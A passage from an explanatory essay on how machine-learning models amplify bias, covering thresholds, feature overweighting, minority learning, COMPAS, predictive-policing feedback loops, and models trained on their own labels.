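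Moving the threshold is also the obvious remedy, and it sometimes works well. Wang and Russakovsky noticed that Zhao's model labelled 75.6% of pictures as showing men when the true figure was 71.2%. They moved the threshold until the two figures matched, and amplification on the older measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' own correction lowered it only to 0.021.

The same fix would not help the bank, because its model already approves half of all applicants, as the officers did. To restore approval rates of 60% and 40%, the bank would need a threshold of about 0.57 for A and 0.43 for B. With a standard deviation of 0.1, its agreement with the officers would fall from 62% to 60%. That loss of accuracy is small, but the bank would be rejecting people from A who score higher than people it accepts from B, purely because of their group. Better information about individual applicants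 would avoid both problems. If it doubled the standard deviation of the scores to 0.2, the gap in approval rates would shrink from 68 points to 38, and agreement would rise from 62% to 68%.

### Weak features with too much weight

Some amplification comes from the way training works, and developers can remove it without losing accuracy. Most models learn by gradient descent, which starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on the training data. Leino and colleagues found that when training examples are scarce, gradient descent gives too much weight to features that are only slightly informative. This excess weight adds up if most of the weak features point towards the same decision, but roughly cancels out if they are evenly split between "yes" and "no".

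One experiment used artificial data in which exactly half the cases were "yes". The data had one strong feature for each answer and 1,000 weak features that all pointed slightly towards "yes". The best possible classifier would have answered "yes" half the time, but the trained model did so about 74% of the time. In similar simulations, the effect shrank as the number of training examples grew from 100 to 1,000.

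The shop chain's model could have the same fault. An application contains dozens of small details, such as hobbies and turns of phrase, and many of them might be slightly more common among women and among applicants whom recruiters rejected. If the model gives them all too much weight, women's scores will fall further than the records justify. This extrapolates from the work of Leino and colleagues, who measured how often models predicted each class and did not compare protected groups.

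The researchers' most effective remedy keeps only the features that push predictions most strongly in each direction and deletes the rest. They search for the number to keep, requiring that the model make no more errors on its training data than before. On a prostate cancer dataset, this cut the over-prediction of one class from 47 percentage points to 10 and raised accuracy from 53% to 90%. In a neural network that predicts whether a face has been labelled attractive, over-prediction fell from 7.7 points to 0.2, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 80%. On a colon cancer dataset, over-prediction fell only from 23.1 points to 22.6, and on one other dataset accuracy fell by one point. The researchers chose data with very many features, where overweighting does the most harm, so a lender with twenty features and a million past loans should expect a smaller benefit.

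### When the group is easier to see than the answer

A model also amplifies bias when group membership is the easiest thing to learn. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* tests this with pictures of objects, which let the researchers control the exact amount of bias. They randomly divided 100 kinds of object into a positive and a negative half, and trained neural networks to tell which half a picture belonged to. To create two groups, they inverted the colors of some pictures. In one version, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. Inversion had no bearing on what the object was, but it was a useful clue to the answer and easy to detect. A network trained to detect it was right 96% of the time.

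When inversion was unrelated to the correct answer, the networks had no bias to amplify. At intermediate levels of bias, they consistently amplified it. Amplification was greatest early in training, when the networks were already right about pictures that fitted the pattern, such as inverted negatives, but nearly always wrong about those that did not. It declined as the networks learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly near the end.

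Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the networks had to detect inversion and the kind of object defined the group. The networks then reduced bias early in training. In the second, each picture blended two images, one showing the class and the other the group, and the networks amplified bias only when the group image was clearer.

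Hiring probably resembles the bad case. An applicant's first name or women's college immediately identifies her sex, but her ability to sell is hard to judge from an application.

Amplification also depended on the network's capacity (how complicated a pattern it can learn), first falling and then rising as capacity increased. Small networks amplified bias because they could learn little beyond the easy clue. Large networks could learn the objects too, but the researchers suspect that these networks also used the group to make their predictions more confident.

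This suggests that developers should consider amplification as well as accuracy when they choose a model's size, training time and other settings. The two goals can conflict, as they did for weight decay, a setting that limits capacity by discouraging large weights. Accuracy was highest at a weight decay of 0.00019, but amplification was lowest at 0.00052. Developers who look only at accuracy will therefore tend to accept more amplification than necessary, but to measure amplification they have to know which group each person belongs to. More training data can both improve accuracy and reduce amplification, although very small training sets also produced little amplification, apparently because the networks had not learned the bias at all.

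### One model for two groups

Training can widen a gap in errors as well as a gap in decisions when one model is used for groups in which the same features predict different things. For example, a break in employment might predict poor sales for men but be unrelated to sales for women.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare two ways of using the same data. A developer can train a separate model for each group or one model for everybody. The difference between the groups' errors under separate models is the expected difficulty disparity (EDD), since one group may simply be harder to predict. The difference under the shared model is the observed difficulty disparity (ODD). Their measure of amplification is the ratio of the two:

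ADD = ODD/EDD.

Suppose that separate models have average errors of 10 for men and 12 for women, and a shared model has errors of 9 and 15. The gap between the groups is 2 with separate models (the EDD) and 6 with the shared model (the ODD), so the disparity has tripled, giving an ADD of 3. An ADD above 1 counts as amplification. The baseline is the error gap that separate models would have if trained on the data, not the gap recorded in the data, so a model could have an ADD of 3 while approving each group at exactly the rate found in the records.

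Subramonian and colleagues derive formulas for the ADD in linear models and in a simplified neural network. They show that sharing can amplify the disparity even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading correlations. In one setting, with three features for every four training examples, models with more parameters than examples generally amplified the disparity, while smaller models generally reduced it.

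Training one model on both groups can also help the worse-off group. In one experiment, researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and trained networks to tell low digits from high ones. They mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red. A network trained on both had similar error rates for the two colours, because what it learned from the red digits also applied to the green. By the same logic, if loan officers judged group B more erratically than group A but by the same criteria, a shared model could serve B better than one trained only on B.

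For large models, the theory suggests penalising large weights more heavily or stopping training sooner. Either change brings the ADD close to 1 if taken far enough, but a model that has barely trained predicts badly for everyone. Subramonian and colleagues therefore advise developers to look for a setting that balances amplification against overall error.

### Learning the majority first

A model can also serve a group poorly just because the group is small. Gradient descent reduces the total error over all the training examples, and a group that makes up 3% of them contributes little to that total. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) compares a "stereotypical" model that fits only the majority with a "representative" one that fits everybody. It proves that when the minority is small and varies little, the two models have very similar weights. Almost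 everywhere outside the small region around them, a step that reduces the total error also reduces the majority's error, so training can arrive near the stereotypical model before it has learned anything particular to the minority. Moving from there to the representative model requires only a small change in the weights, but it is slow because the remaining error is too small to change them much at each step.

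Researchers measured how slowly a network learns a minority by counting the passes through the data it needed to classify 90% of all cases correctly, and then how many more it needed to reach 90% on the minority. On US census data, where the minority was women with high incomes (3% of the training set), the extra training came to 416% of the original amount. If the network reached 90% overall after 10 passes, it would need about 42 more to reach 90% for these women. Because the correct answer for all of them is "high income", every error classes a well-paid woman as a low earner. A developer who stopped after 10 passes would have a model that was 90% accurate overall but still made this error too often.

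The delay depends on more than the group's size. On satellite images, a minority that also made up about 3% of the data needed only 45% more training. In a third dataset, the researchers cut one of ten classes to 1% of its usual number of images. The smallest network then needed 450% more training, and the largest needed 145% more.

Bachoc and colleagues conclude that developers should use larger networks and train them for longer, but Subramonian and colleagues found that longer training increases amplification in large models. Bachoc and colleagues studied when a model begins to recognise a rare group, mostly using accuracy on the training data, while Subramonian and colleagues studied how a finished model's errors on new data differ between groups. Bachoc and colleagues also warn that very large models may pick up misleading correlations. In the picture experiments, amplification declined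 for a long time and then rose slightly. These results don't support a general rule about training time, so developers have to measure the gap in errors between groups on new cases at several points in training.

Amplification also depends partly on chance. Wang and Russakovsky trained the same networks several times with different random starting points and found that accuracy hardly changed, while amplification often varied widely. A developer could therefore train ten versions and keep the one that amplifies least, with almost no loss of accuracy, provided that it also amplifies less on new data. Because of this variation, differences between single runs are weak evidence, yet 25 of the 48 recent fairness papers they checked included no margin of error.

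### COMPAS: no amplification, unequal errors

Courts in the United States use software called COMPAS to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Wang and Russakovsky applied their amplification measure to its predictions for two racial groups, moving the threshold for "high risk" across the scale. Amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, but the false positive rate differed greatly by race at every realistic one. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) quotes the best-known figure, from the news organisation ProPublica, that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be misclassified as higher risk.

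Both results can be true because the measure counts how many people in each group the software labels high risk and ignores whether those labels are correct for each person. It also assumes the records are correct, so software that faithfully reproduces a racial bias in arrests scores zero. Wang and Russakovsky note this limitation and recommend their measure for tasks where the recorded labels are true and the software should match them, such as detecting fake social media accounts.

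They attribute the near-zero result to the calibration of COMPAS scores within each racial group. Calibration can't be the whole explanation, because the bank's scores are also calibrated and produce a value of 0.24. The scale also makes small changes look negligible. With two groups, a value of 0.05 means the gap has widened by 10 points.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that ordinary AI models make the racial bias in COMPAS data worse. They trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that they consider similar to COMPAS, on ProPublica's data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as everyone else to be high risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They report these figures as ratios of 0.48 and 0.38, where 1 would be equality, and attribute 20.58% of the bias in the output to the model and the rest to the data.

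That percentage is how much the disparity grew. Measured as the distance from 1, the disparity rises from 0.518 in the data to 0.625 with the model, an increase of 20.58%. The model accounts for about 17% of the final disparity.

The two studies do not contradict each other, because they compare different things.

| | Wang and Russakovsky | Cofone and Khern-am-nuai |
|---|---|---|
| Model | COMPAS | A new logistic regression |
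| Baseline | Rearrests | COMPAS's own high and low scores |
| Unit | Percentage points | Ratio |
| Result | Close to zero | Disparity up by 20.58% |

The most important difference is the baseline, since the new model learned to predict whether COMPAS had given someone a high score, not whether police arrested that person again. The result therefore shows that a model imitating COMPAS exaggerates the racial gap in COMPAS's scores, but not that COMPAS itself exaggerates the gap in arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai infer that COMPAS probably amplifies bias by at least as much, reasoning that models like theirs perform better than COMPAS, but their experiment did not test this. The threshold effect may explain part of what they found. Fewer than half of the scores were high, and a model that can't predict a minority outcome well will predict it too rarely, especially in the group where it is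 less common. That would raise the ratio between the groups' rates of predicted high scores even if the gap in percentage points hardly changed.

Changing the baseline can reverse whether a model appears to amplify bias or reduce it. Wang and Russakovsky tested which pronouns a language model linked with which occupations when it filled in missing words. The model amplified bias by 0.14 compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", but the same output reduced bias by 0.13 compared with the actual share of men and women in US jobs.

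### What it costs to remove the bias in the records

Deleting weak features or gathering more data can bring a model's disparity back towards the one in its training data with little or no loss of accuracy. Closing the remaining gap usually appears to reduce accuracy substantially. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarise a 2023 study of mortgage lending by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, who trained a model on lenders' past decisions and found that it increased the racial bias in them by over 13%. A correction then cut the difference in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. The number of Black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of other applicants rose by 6%. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 for Black applicants.

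Accuracy here means agreement with the lenders' decisions, as it meant agreement with the selectors' decisions at St George's, so approving Black applicants whom the lenders wrongly refused lowers accuracy. Some of the new approvals may also be bad loans, and it is impossible to distinguish these from the corrected refusals because the data contain only the lenders' decisions.

How much accuracy a model appears to lose when it is corrected for bias depends heavily on the correction. On the COMPAS data, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai required the model to label equal shares of Black people and others high risk. Its accuracy dropped from 76% to 53% for Black people and from 82% to 78% for everyone else. When they required equal error rates instead, accuracy fell only from 74% to 69% for Black people and rose from 80% to 82% for everyone else.

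They argue that neither drop really harms society, because arrests are a biased record of crime and the corrections counteract that bias. They say public safety suffers only if a correction is larger than the bias in the arrests. This reasoning is sound, but the size of that bias is hard to know without a record of actual offences.

Amplification may also matter in law. Some lawyers worry that US courts would treat a correction for bias in society as illegal affirmative action. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that correcting bias the model has added is different, because it removes an inequality that would not exist without the software. This defence covers only the part of the disparity that comes from the model, so a company that relied on it would first have to show how large that part is and what baseline it is measured against.

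## How a system's decisions shape the data it learns from next

A bank can see whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and police observe crimes only where they patrol. A model that makes these decisions therefore selects its own future training data, and a wrong decision can prevent the collection of data that would correct it. This feedback loop can enlarge a disparity with each round of training, even if nobody becomes more prejudiced.

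Much of the research concerns predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crimes to forecast where more will happen and police patrol those places. The best-known product, PredPol, uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Its mathematics comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock raises the risk of others nearby. The predicted rate of crime in a place at time t is

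λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the place's usual rate and the sum runs over its past crimes, which happened at times tᵢ. The number θ is how many further crimes each one tends to set off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. The formula contains no information about residents. But every crime that enters the records raises the forecast for that place, including crimes that officers found only because an earlier forecast sent them there.

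### One officer and two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer who can patrol either of two districts, A and B. An urn represents the officer's records, with a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer patrols A next.

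The assumptions are generous to the police, since the officer treats both districts alike and discovers crime at its true rate. We also assume for now that residents report nothing, so all new records come from patrols.

If crime is equally common in the two districts, each should get half the patrols. The urn's mix of colours does settle in the long run, but the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. More starting data makes the result more predictable but no more accurate. If the urn starts with 609 red balls and 379 black, the numbers of past incidents in the two Oakland districts that had the most, A will end up with about 62% of patrols, give or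 take a couple of points, even if the true rates are equal.

The average of that distribution is the share of red balls at the start. So when crime rates are equal, the loop doesn't amplify the disparity on average, but it never corrects it. An officer who chose districts by tossing a coin would eventually learn that the rates were the same.

The result is worse when the rates differ slightly. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. If a share x of the balls is red, the chance that the next new ball is red is

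0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)).

When x is 50%, 47.6% of new balls are red, which is A's true share of crime. But adding balls in that proportion pulls x below 50%, so the officer visits A less often. By the time x has fallen to 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are red. Whatever the mix in the urn, the new balls contain proportionally fewer red ones than the urn does, so x keeps falling towards zero and in the end every patrol goes to B. The records count B's extra crime twice, because B has slightly more crime and also gets more visits.

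The proof gives the urn's final state but not the time needed to reach it, which can be extremely long. On the average path from an even split, B's records would have to grow about 177,000-fold before A's share of patrols fell to a quarter. Convergence is faster when crime rates differ more, or when the model drops old records, which gives recent patrols more influence. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with drug-crime rates estimated for Oakland and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, patrols had converged on the busier district.

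### Crimes that residents report

Police records also contain crimes that residents report, and those reach the file wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose that patrol discoveries carry a weight w in the data and residents' reports carry 1 − w. Let a and b be the crime rates in A and B, with b the higher, and suppose that discoveries and reports both reflect them accurately. The formula from Ensign and colleagues for A's long-run share of patrols then becomes

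x = ν − √(ν² − (1 − w)a/Δ),

with Δ = w(b − a) and ν = ½ + (1 − w)(a + b)/(2Δ).

Here Δ measures how much the difference in discoveries shifts patrols towards B. For rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, Δ is 0.005 and ν is 11, so x = 11 − √(121 − 10), or 46%. The correct share is 10/21, or 48%. The table gives results for other weights and for a pair of districts that differ more.

| Weight on patrol discoveries | A's share of patrols, rates of 10% and 11% | A's share of patrols, rates of 10% and 20% |
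|---|---|---|
| 0% (correct share) | 48% | 33% |
| 50% | 46% | 27% |
| 95% | 29% | 5% |
| 99% | 9% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Crimes that residents report help keep the model's estimates close to actual crime rates. When two districts have similar rates, the error is small until crimes discovered by police dominate the data. The feedback loop should therefore matter less for burglary, which victims usually report, than for drug possession, which usually has no victim to report it. The loop also matters more when crime rates really differ between districts. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is when a forecast would be useful, since a city with the same crime rate everywhere doesn't need one.

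### Discarding some of what patrols find

The remedy is to give less weight to crimes discovered in heavily patrolled places. Suppose A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%. Ensign and colleagues would leave out of the training data 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. If crime rates are equal, A and B then contribute equally to the data, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. If the rates are 10% and 11%, new balls enter the urn in the ratio 10 to 11 however patrols are currently split, and the urn's contents converge on that ratio. Weighting each discovery by the inverse of the patrol rate would have the same effect. Survey researchers do this when some people were more likely than others to be sampled.

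Residents' reports don't need this discount. If the data also includes them, the officer should count them in full for the district that wasn't patrolled.

The correction changes the input data, so a police force could apply it without altering its software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm with the Oakland data, simulating a year of patrols 300 times. Without the correction, the allocation of patrols varied wildly between runs and did not converge on the correct rates. The corrected allocation was still noisy but fluctuated around those rates.

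But the method requires every district to have some chance of a patrol. In these simulations the officer chose at random, with better odds for the district with the higher forecast. If a force sends officers only to the twenty places at the top of a list, no weighting can recover the crimes they had no chance to discover elsewhere. The force would have to send some patrols to other places at random, much as hiring algorithms that explore select some applicants whose prospects are uncertain to learn how they turn out. The correction also assumes that an hour of patrol reveals crime equally well everywhere. If officers search people more readily in B, the number of crimes discovered there will still be too high after the discount. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if reports and discoveries no longer reflect the true crime rates.

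### Oakland: a simulated loop

The urn model developed from an earlier simulation. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac wanted to compare police records with a measure of crime that did not come from the police. They chose drug offences because a national health survey collects data on drug use. By combining the survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics, they estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city. The estimates were fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

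Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011 to see which places it flagged. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. They wrote that such software predicts where policing will happen rather than where crime will happen.

The algorithm produced that disparity by reproducing the pattern in its data, without a feedback loop. To create a loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police and fed the additional crimes back into it. The gap between its forecasts for the targeted places and those for the rest of the city then kept widening. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what happens if extra patrols find extra crime, but not whether they do.

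Critics objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests, and does not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland file included incidents that led to no arrest. She also argued that residents' willingness to report crime varies between neighbourhoods, and that the loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. These are good answers, but the objection about drug crime still has some force. Police find many drug offences themselves, which puts drug crime near the bottom of the table above and burglary near the top.

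### Los Angeles: a trial with real patrols

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a test of how predictive policing software affected real arrests. Brantingham and Mohler were among PredPol's founders. The trial ran in three Los Angeles Police Department divisions from November 2011 to January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, and instructions to patrol them when they had time. An algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days and a police analyst drew it on the others, and the officers did not know which they had. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

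The racial composition of arrests hardly differed. Across the three divisions, Black people made up 41.0% of arrests of Black, Latino and white people on the analysts' days and 40.6% on the algorithm's days. The total number of arrests was also similar. For people who live in these divisions, these results are reassuring about the immediate effect of replacing the analysts with the algorithm.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, from 169 on the analysts' days to 326 on the algorithm's. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, because the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per reported crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in one division and did not change significantly in the other two. The Black share of arrests in the boxes rose from 49% to 56%. The researchers compared the groups within each division and found that chance could explain the difference.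 But with so few arrests, the data are also compatible with a rise of ten points or more.

The trial could not have detected the kind of loop in the Oakland simulation. Its algorithm learned from crimes reported mostly by the public, so an additional arrest for drug possession in a box did not raise the next forecast there. Days using the algorithm's maps also alternated with days using the analysts' maps in the same divisions. Any distortion that built up in the records over months could therefore have affected both sets of maps, and comparing one day with another would miss it.

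Brantingham and colleagues note that they also had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest, and could not tell whether the arrests on both kinds of day were already biased. They say pessimism may be warranted if a system forecasts arrests or offences that officers can choose to ignore. Their figures support this, since the additional 157 arrests in the algorithm's boxes would have become training data if it had learned from arrests.

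Patrols can also weaken a loop by preventing crime, which the urn model leaves out. With an average amount of patrolling in Los Angeles, reported crime fell by 7.4% on days when police used the algorithm's forecasts and by 3.5% on days when they used analysts' forecasts, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), which used data from a large US jurisdiction, also found that algorithm-prompted patrols reduced serious property crime. If fewer burglaries happen where the police go, fewer enter the records, and the next forecast for that place is lower. Whether a disparity grows therefore depends on whether patrols uncover more crime than they prevent.

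### Models trained on their own answers

In policing, the model influences which cases enter the data. A model can also supply the labels. If a photo service suggests tags and users accept them, the next version of the service may learn from those tags as if people had written them.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the danger with pictures of women who work in health care. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which. The most accurate model calls all of them nurses, for the same reason that the bank's model rounded each applicant's score to a yes or a no. If models label 80% of new pictures and people label the rest, then of every 100 new pictures, models will label 80 as nurses and people will label about 13 as nurses. The share of nurses in the data rises from 67% towards 93%. The model's labels cannot become more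 skewed, since it already calls everyone a nurse, but the data that might have corrected it becomes more skewed.

A model that labelled a random two-thirds of the pictures "nurse" would often be wrong about individuals, but it would not change the proportions. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the models it produces have nearly the same bias as their training data. They define the calibration error, δ, as the largest difference between the two biases. Consistent calibration differs from ordinary calibration, which the bank's scores had even though its decisions widened the gap.

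Suppose each round adds m cases labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias will never differ from the bias in the original human labels by more than

((m + k)/m) × δ,

however many rounds there are, provided that δ does not increase as the dataset grows. A short calculation shows where the factor comes from. Let e be the excess bias in the data once it has stopped growing. The model then has an excess of at most e + δ, and it labels a share k/(m + k) of the new cases. For the data to stay where they are, e must equal (e + δ)k/(m + k), which gives e = δk/m. Adding δ for the model's own error gives the bound.

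At the shop chain, the first model widened the gap between men and women from 6 points to 8. If no later model adds more than 2 points to the gap in its own training data, δ is 2.

| Share of new records that the model labels | (m + k)/m | Most the gap can grow | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 points | 10 points |
| 80% | 5 | 10 points | 16 points |

If recruiters stopped making decisions and each new model learned from the previous model's decisions, m would be zero and the bound would disappear.

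Experiments with three kinds of data mostly followed this pattern. In the one with the smallest effect, a network learned to classify pictures of ten kinds of object, and half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which models labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share of pictures that the network classified as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points. When models labelled half of the new pictures, the share rose by 0.3 points. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was ten times larger by the end.

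Gender bias grew much more. Taori and Hashimoto trained a network on pictures of activities such as cooking and looked at the activities in which people had labelled between 60% and 80% of the participants female. The average across these activities was about 70%, but the first model already predicted 90%. Sixteen rounds later, the figure was 97% when models labelled 80% of the new pictures and 95% when they labelled half. With an initial error of 20 points, the bound allows predictions above 100%, so it is no use here. The networks also exaggerated the male majority in activities where men were more common, so the two errors could cancel out in an average over all activities.

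The third experiment used a small language model, GPT-2, to complete sentences. When it chose its words partly at random, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable wording instead, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the bound allowed. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, and language models may not meet the conditions that keep it small. A loop can also reduce a bias. The most probable completions were less toxic than the dataset's text, and became even less toxic over successive rounds.

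Choosing at random is hard to justify to a job applicant, even if it protects the next dataset. Recording which decisions a model made is easier. Taori and Hashimoto report that researchers at Google watermarked the output of their translation software because they feared training it on its own translations. An employer could likewise mark every rejection made by software and leave those records out when it retrains the model.

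### When people learn from the model

Marking the model's decisions helps only if the remaining human decisions are independent of the model. Taori and Hashimoto assume that people keep labelling cases as they did at the start. In experiments with 1,401 participants in total, Glickman and Sharot found that this assumption may not hold (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024).

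In the main experiment, 50 people saw each array of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sad, but the participants called 53% of all the arrays sad. A neural network trained on these 5,000 judgements called 65% of new arrays sad.

They then recruited another 50 people, who called 49.9% of arrays sad before using the network. In each of the next 300 trials, participants gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could change their own. Their first answers drifted towards the network's bias, averaging 56.3% sad over the whole session and reaching 61.4% in the last of six blocks. Participants gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to that array, so the effect went beyond deference to advice.

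In a separate group that saw other people's answers instead of the network's, the rate of "sad" answers rose only from 50.6% to 51.5%. Part of the difference came from the network's stronger bias, and part from whether participants believed the answers came from an AI. In the last block, participants answered "sad" 55.3% of the time when the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, and 54.6% of the time when they presented human answers as an AI's.

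Glickman and Sharot also tested why the network had exaggerated the original bias. They trained it on accurate labels, altered so that 53% were "sad", and its bias was 3 percentage points, the same as in the labels. They then trained it on random labels with the same excess of "sad", and it classified every array as sad. This suggests that noise in the labels caused the exaggeration, much as uninformative features widened the bank's gap.

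A further experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced images of white men 85% of the time. Participants were shown six faces and had to choose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. Algorithms can also improve people's judgments. When people estimated the direction of moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5.

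These experiments cover only part of a loop, because the researchers did not retrain the network on the judgements of the people it had influenced. They also do not know how long the influence lasts, and judging faces for half a second is very different from reading a job application. Still, if recruiters absorb a model's bias even slightly, switching the software off will not restore their earlier judgement. Their decisions will also be a less reliable source of the m human labels that keep the bound small.

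### What researchers have observed in use

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of loop by what a decision changes. The evidence is stronger for some kinds than for others.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies or keeps using a service | People with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant | Researchers have measured worse recognition of these accents; the loop itself is simulated |
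| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions | Experiments such as Glickman and Sharot's |
| Feature | Recorded facts about a person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | A routine part of lending; the effect on bias is simulated |
| Outcome | What happens to a person | A high interest rate makes default more likely | Mainly theoretical |
| Model | Whose outcomes enter the training data | Patrols discover crimes only where they go | Selective records are routine; the growth in disparity is simulated |

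A single system's decisions can affect its future training data in several ways at once. A lender's refusal keeps an applicant's outcome out of the training data, denies her the chance to improve her credit score, and may discourage her from applying again.

Feedback loops can reduce bias as well as increase it. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform whose records at first understated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the platform updated those records with users' actual clicks, the error shrank to almost nothing. In another of their simulations, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble the users who remained. One group fell from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89, which left the platform with far fewer of its members to learn from.

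Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches, is probably the clearest case of a deployed system, rather than a simulated one, contaminating its own data. It persistently overestimated flu between 2011 and 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame a change to Google's search suggestions, which began to show flu-related searches to people who were not ill. The case did not involve a protected group.

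A complete feedback loop in policing requires uneven patrols, records that grow because of those patrols, and a model that learns from those records. There is good field evidence that patrols are uneven. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses anonymised phone data to track where nearly 10,000 officers spent their time in 21 large US cities. After controlling for crime and other differences between neighbourhoods, it finds that police spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents. A neighbourhood with 50 points more Black residents would therefore get about 18% more police time. The study covers police presence in general, whether or not software directed it, so it describes the patrols behind the records a model would start from.

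Evidence on the software's own forecasts comes from journalists. The Markup (2021) noted that few independent researchers had examined such products, because the companies had not released their raw data. It also noted that Lum and Isaac's study used no forecasts from an actual deployment. Its investigation with Gizmodo, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, covered 38 cities and counties and used more than 7 million PredPol predictions that Gizmodo had found unsecured on the web. The software often made far more predictions for neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. This shows a disparity in a deployed system's output, but not that the disparity grew from one round to the next.

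Nobody seems to have published a study that follows a deployed policing model through several rounds of retraining and separates the effect of the patrols it directs from other changes in crime. *FairSense* (2025), a method for examining how a system's fairness changes over time, uses artificial crime data for its policing example. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a deployed example, a model that West Midlands Police in England uses to predict knife crime, but still relies on the mathematical work and The Markup's investigation for the danger of feedback.

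The closest substitute is a simulation based on real crime data from Baltimore. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared three forecasting systems and found that racial bias grew over time in most scenarios. In the exceptions, reported crime shifted to other neighbourhoods and drew the police away from their earlier targets, sometimes reversing which racial group received the most attention. Disparities between neighbourhoods rose more steadily, especially with PredPol and with a method that maps only recent crimes. The researchers did not run the simulation for longer because it would have become hard to distinguish the effect of the loop from changes in crime itself. A police force measuring amplification in its own system would face the same difficulty.

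Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a feedback loop. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of research on software that recommends products and media, explains that a test on a fixed dataset can detect bias already in the data but not how the model's output will change later data. The model can also distort the test data by influencing which cases are recorded. If police patrol mainly where a forecast sends them and then check the forecast against the crimes they discovered, it will look accurate even if there was just as much crime elsewhere.

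## Whether models discriminate more or less than the people they replace

To find out whether a model treats people more equally than the recruiters, judges or lenders it replaces, researchers have to compare its decisions with what those decision-makers would have decided in the same cases. Such comparisons are rare because an organisation usually records only one of the two decisions. The results of existing comparisons conflict, partly because two models built from the same records can have opposite effects on the same group.

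### One company's applicants and two models

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters never met the applicants and rejected 95% of them based on their résumés. The company hired about one in ten of those it interviewed. Black and Hispanic people sent 13% of the applications but made up under 5% of hires, while women accounted for about a third of both applications and hires.

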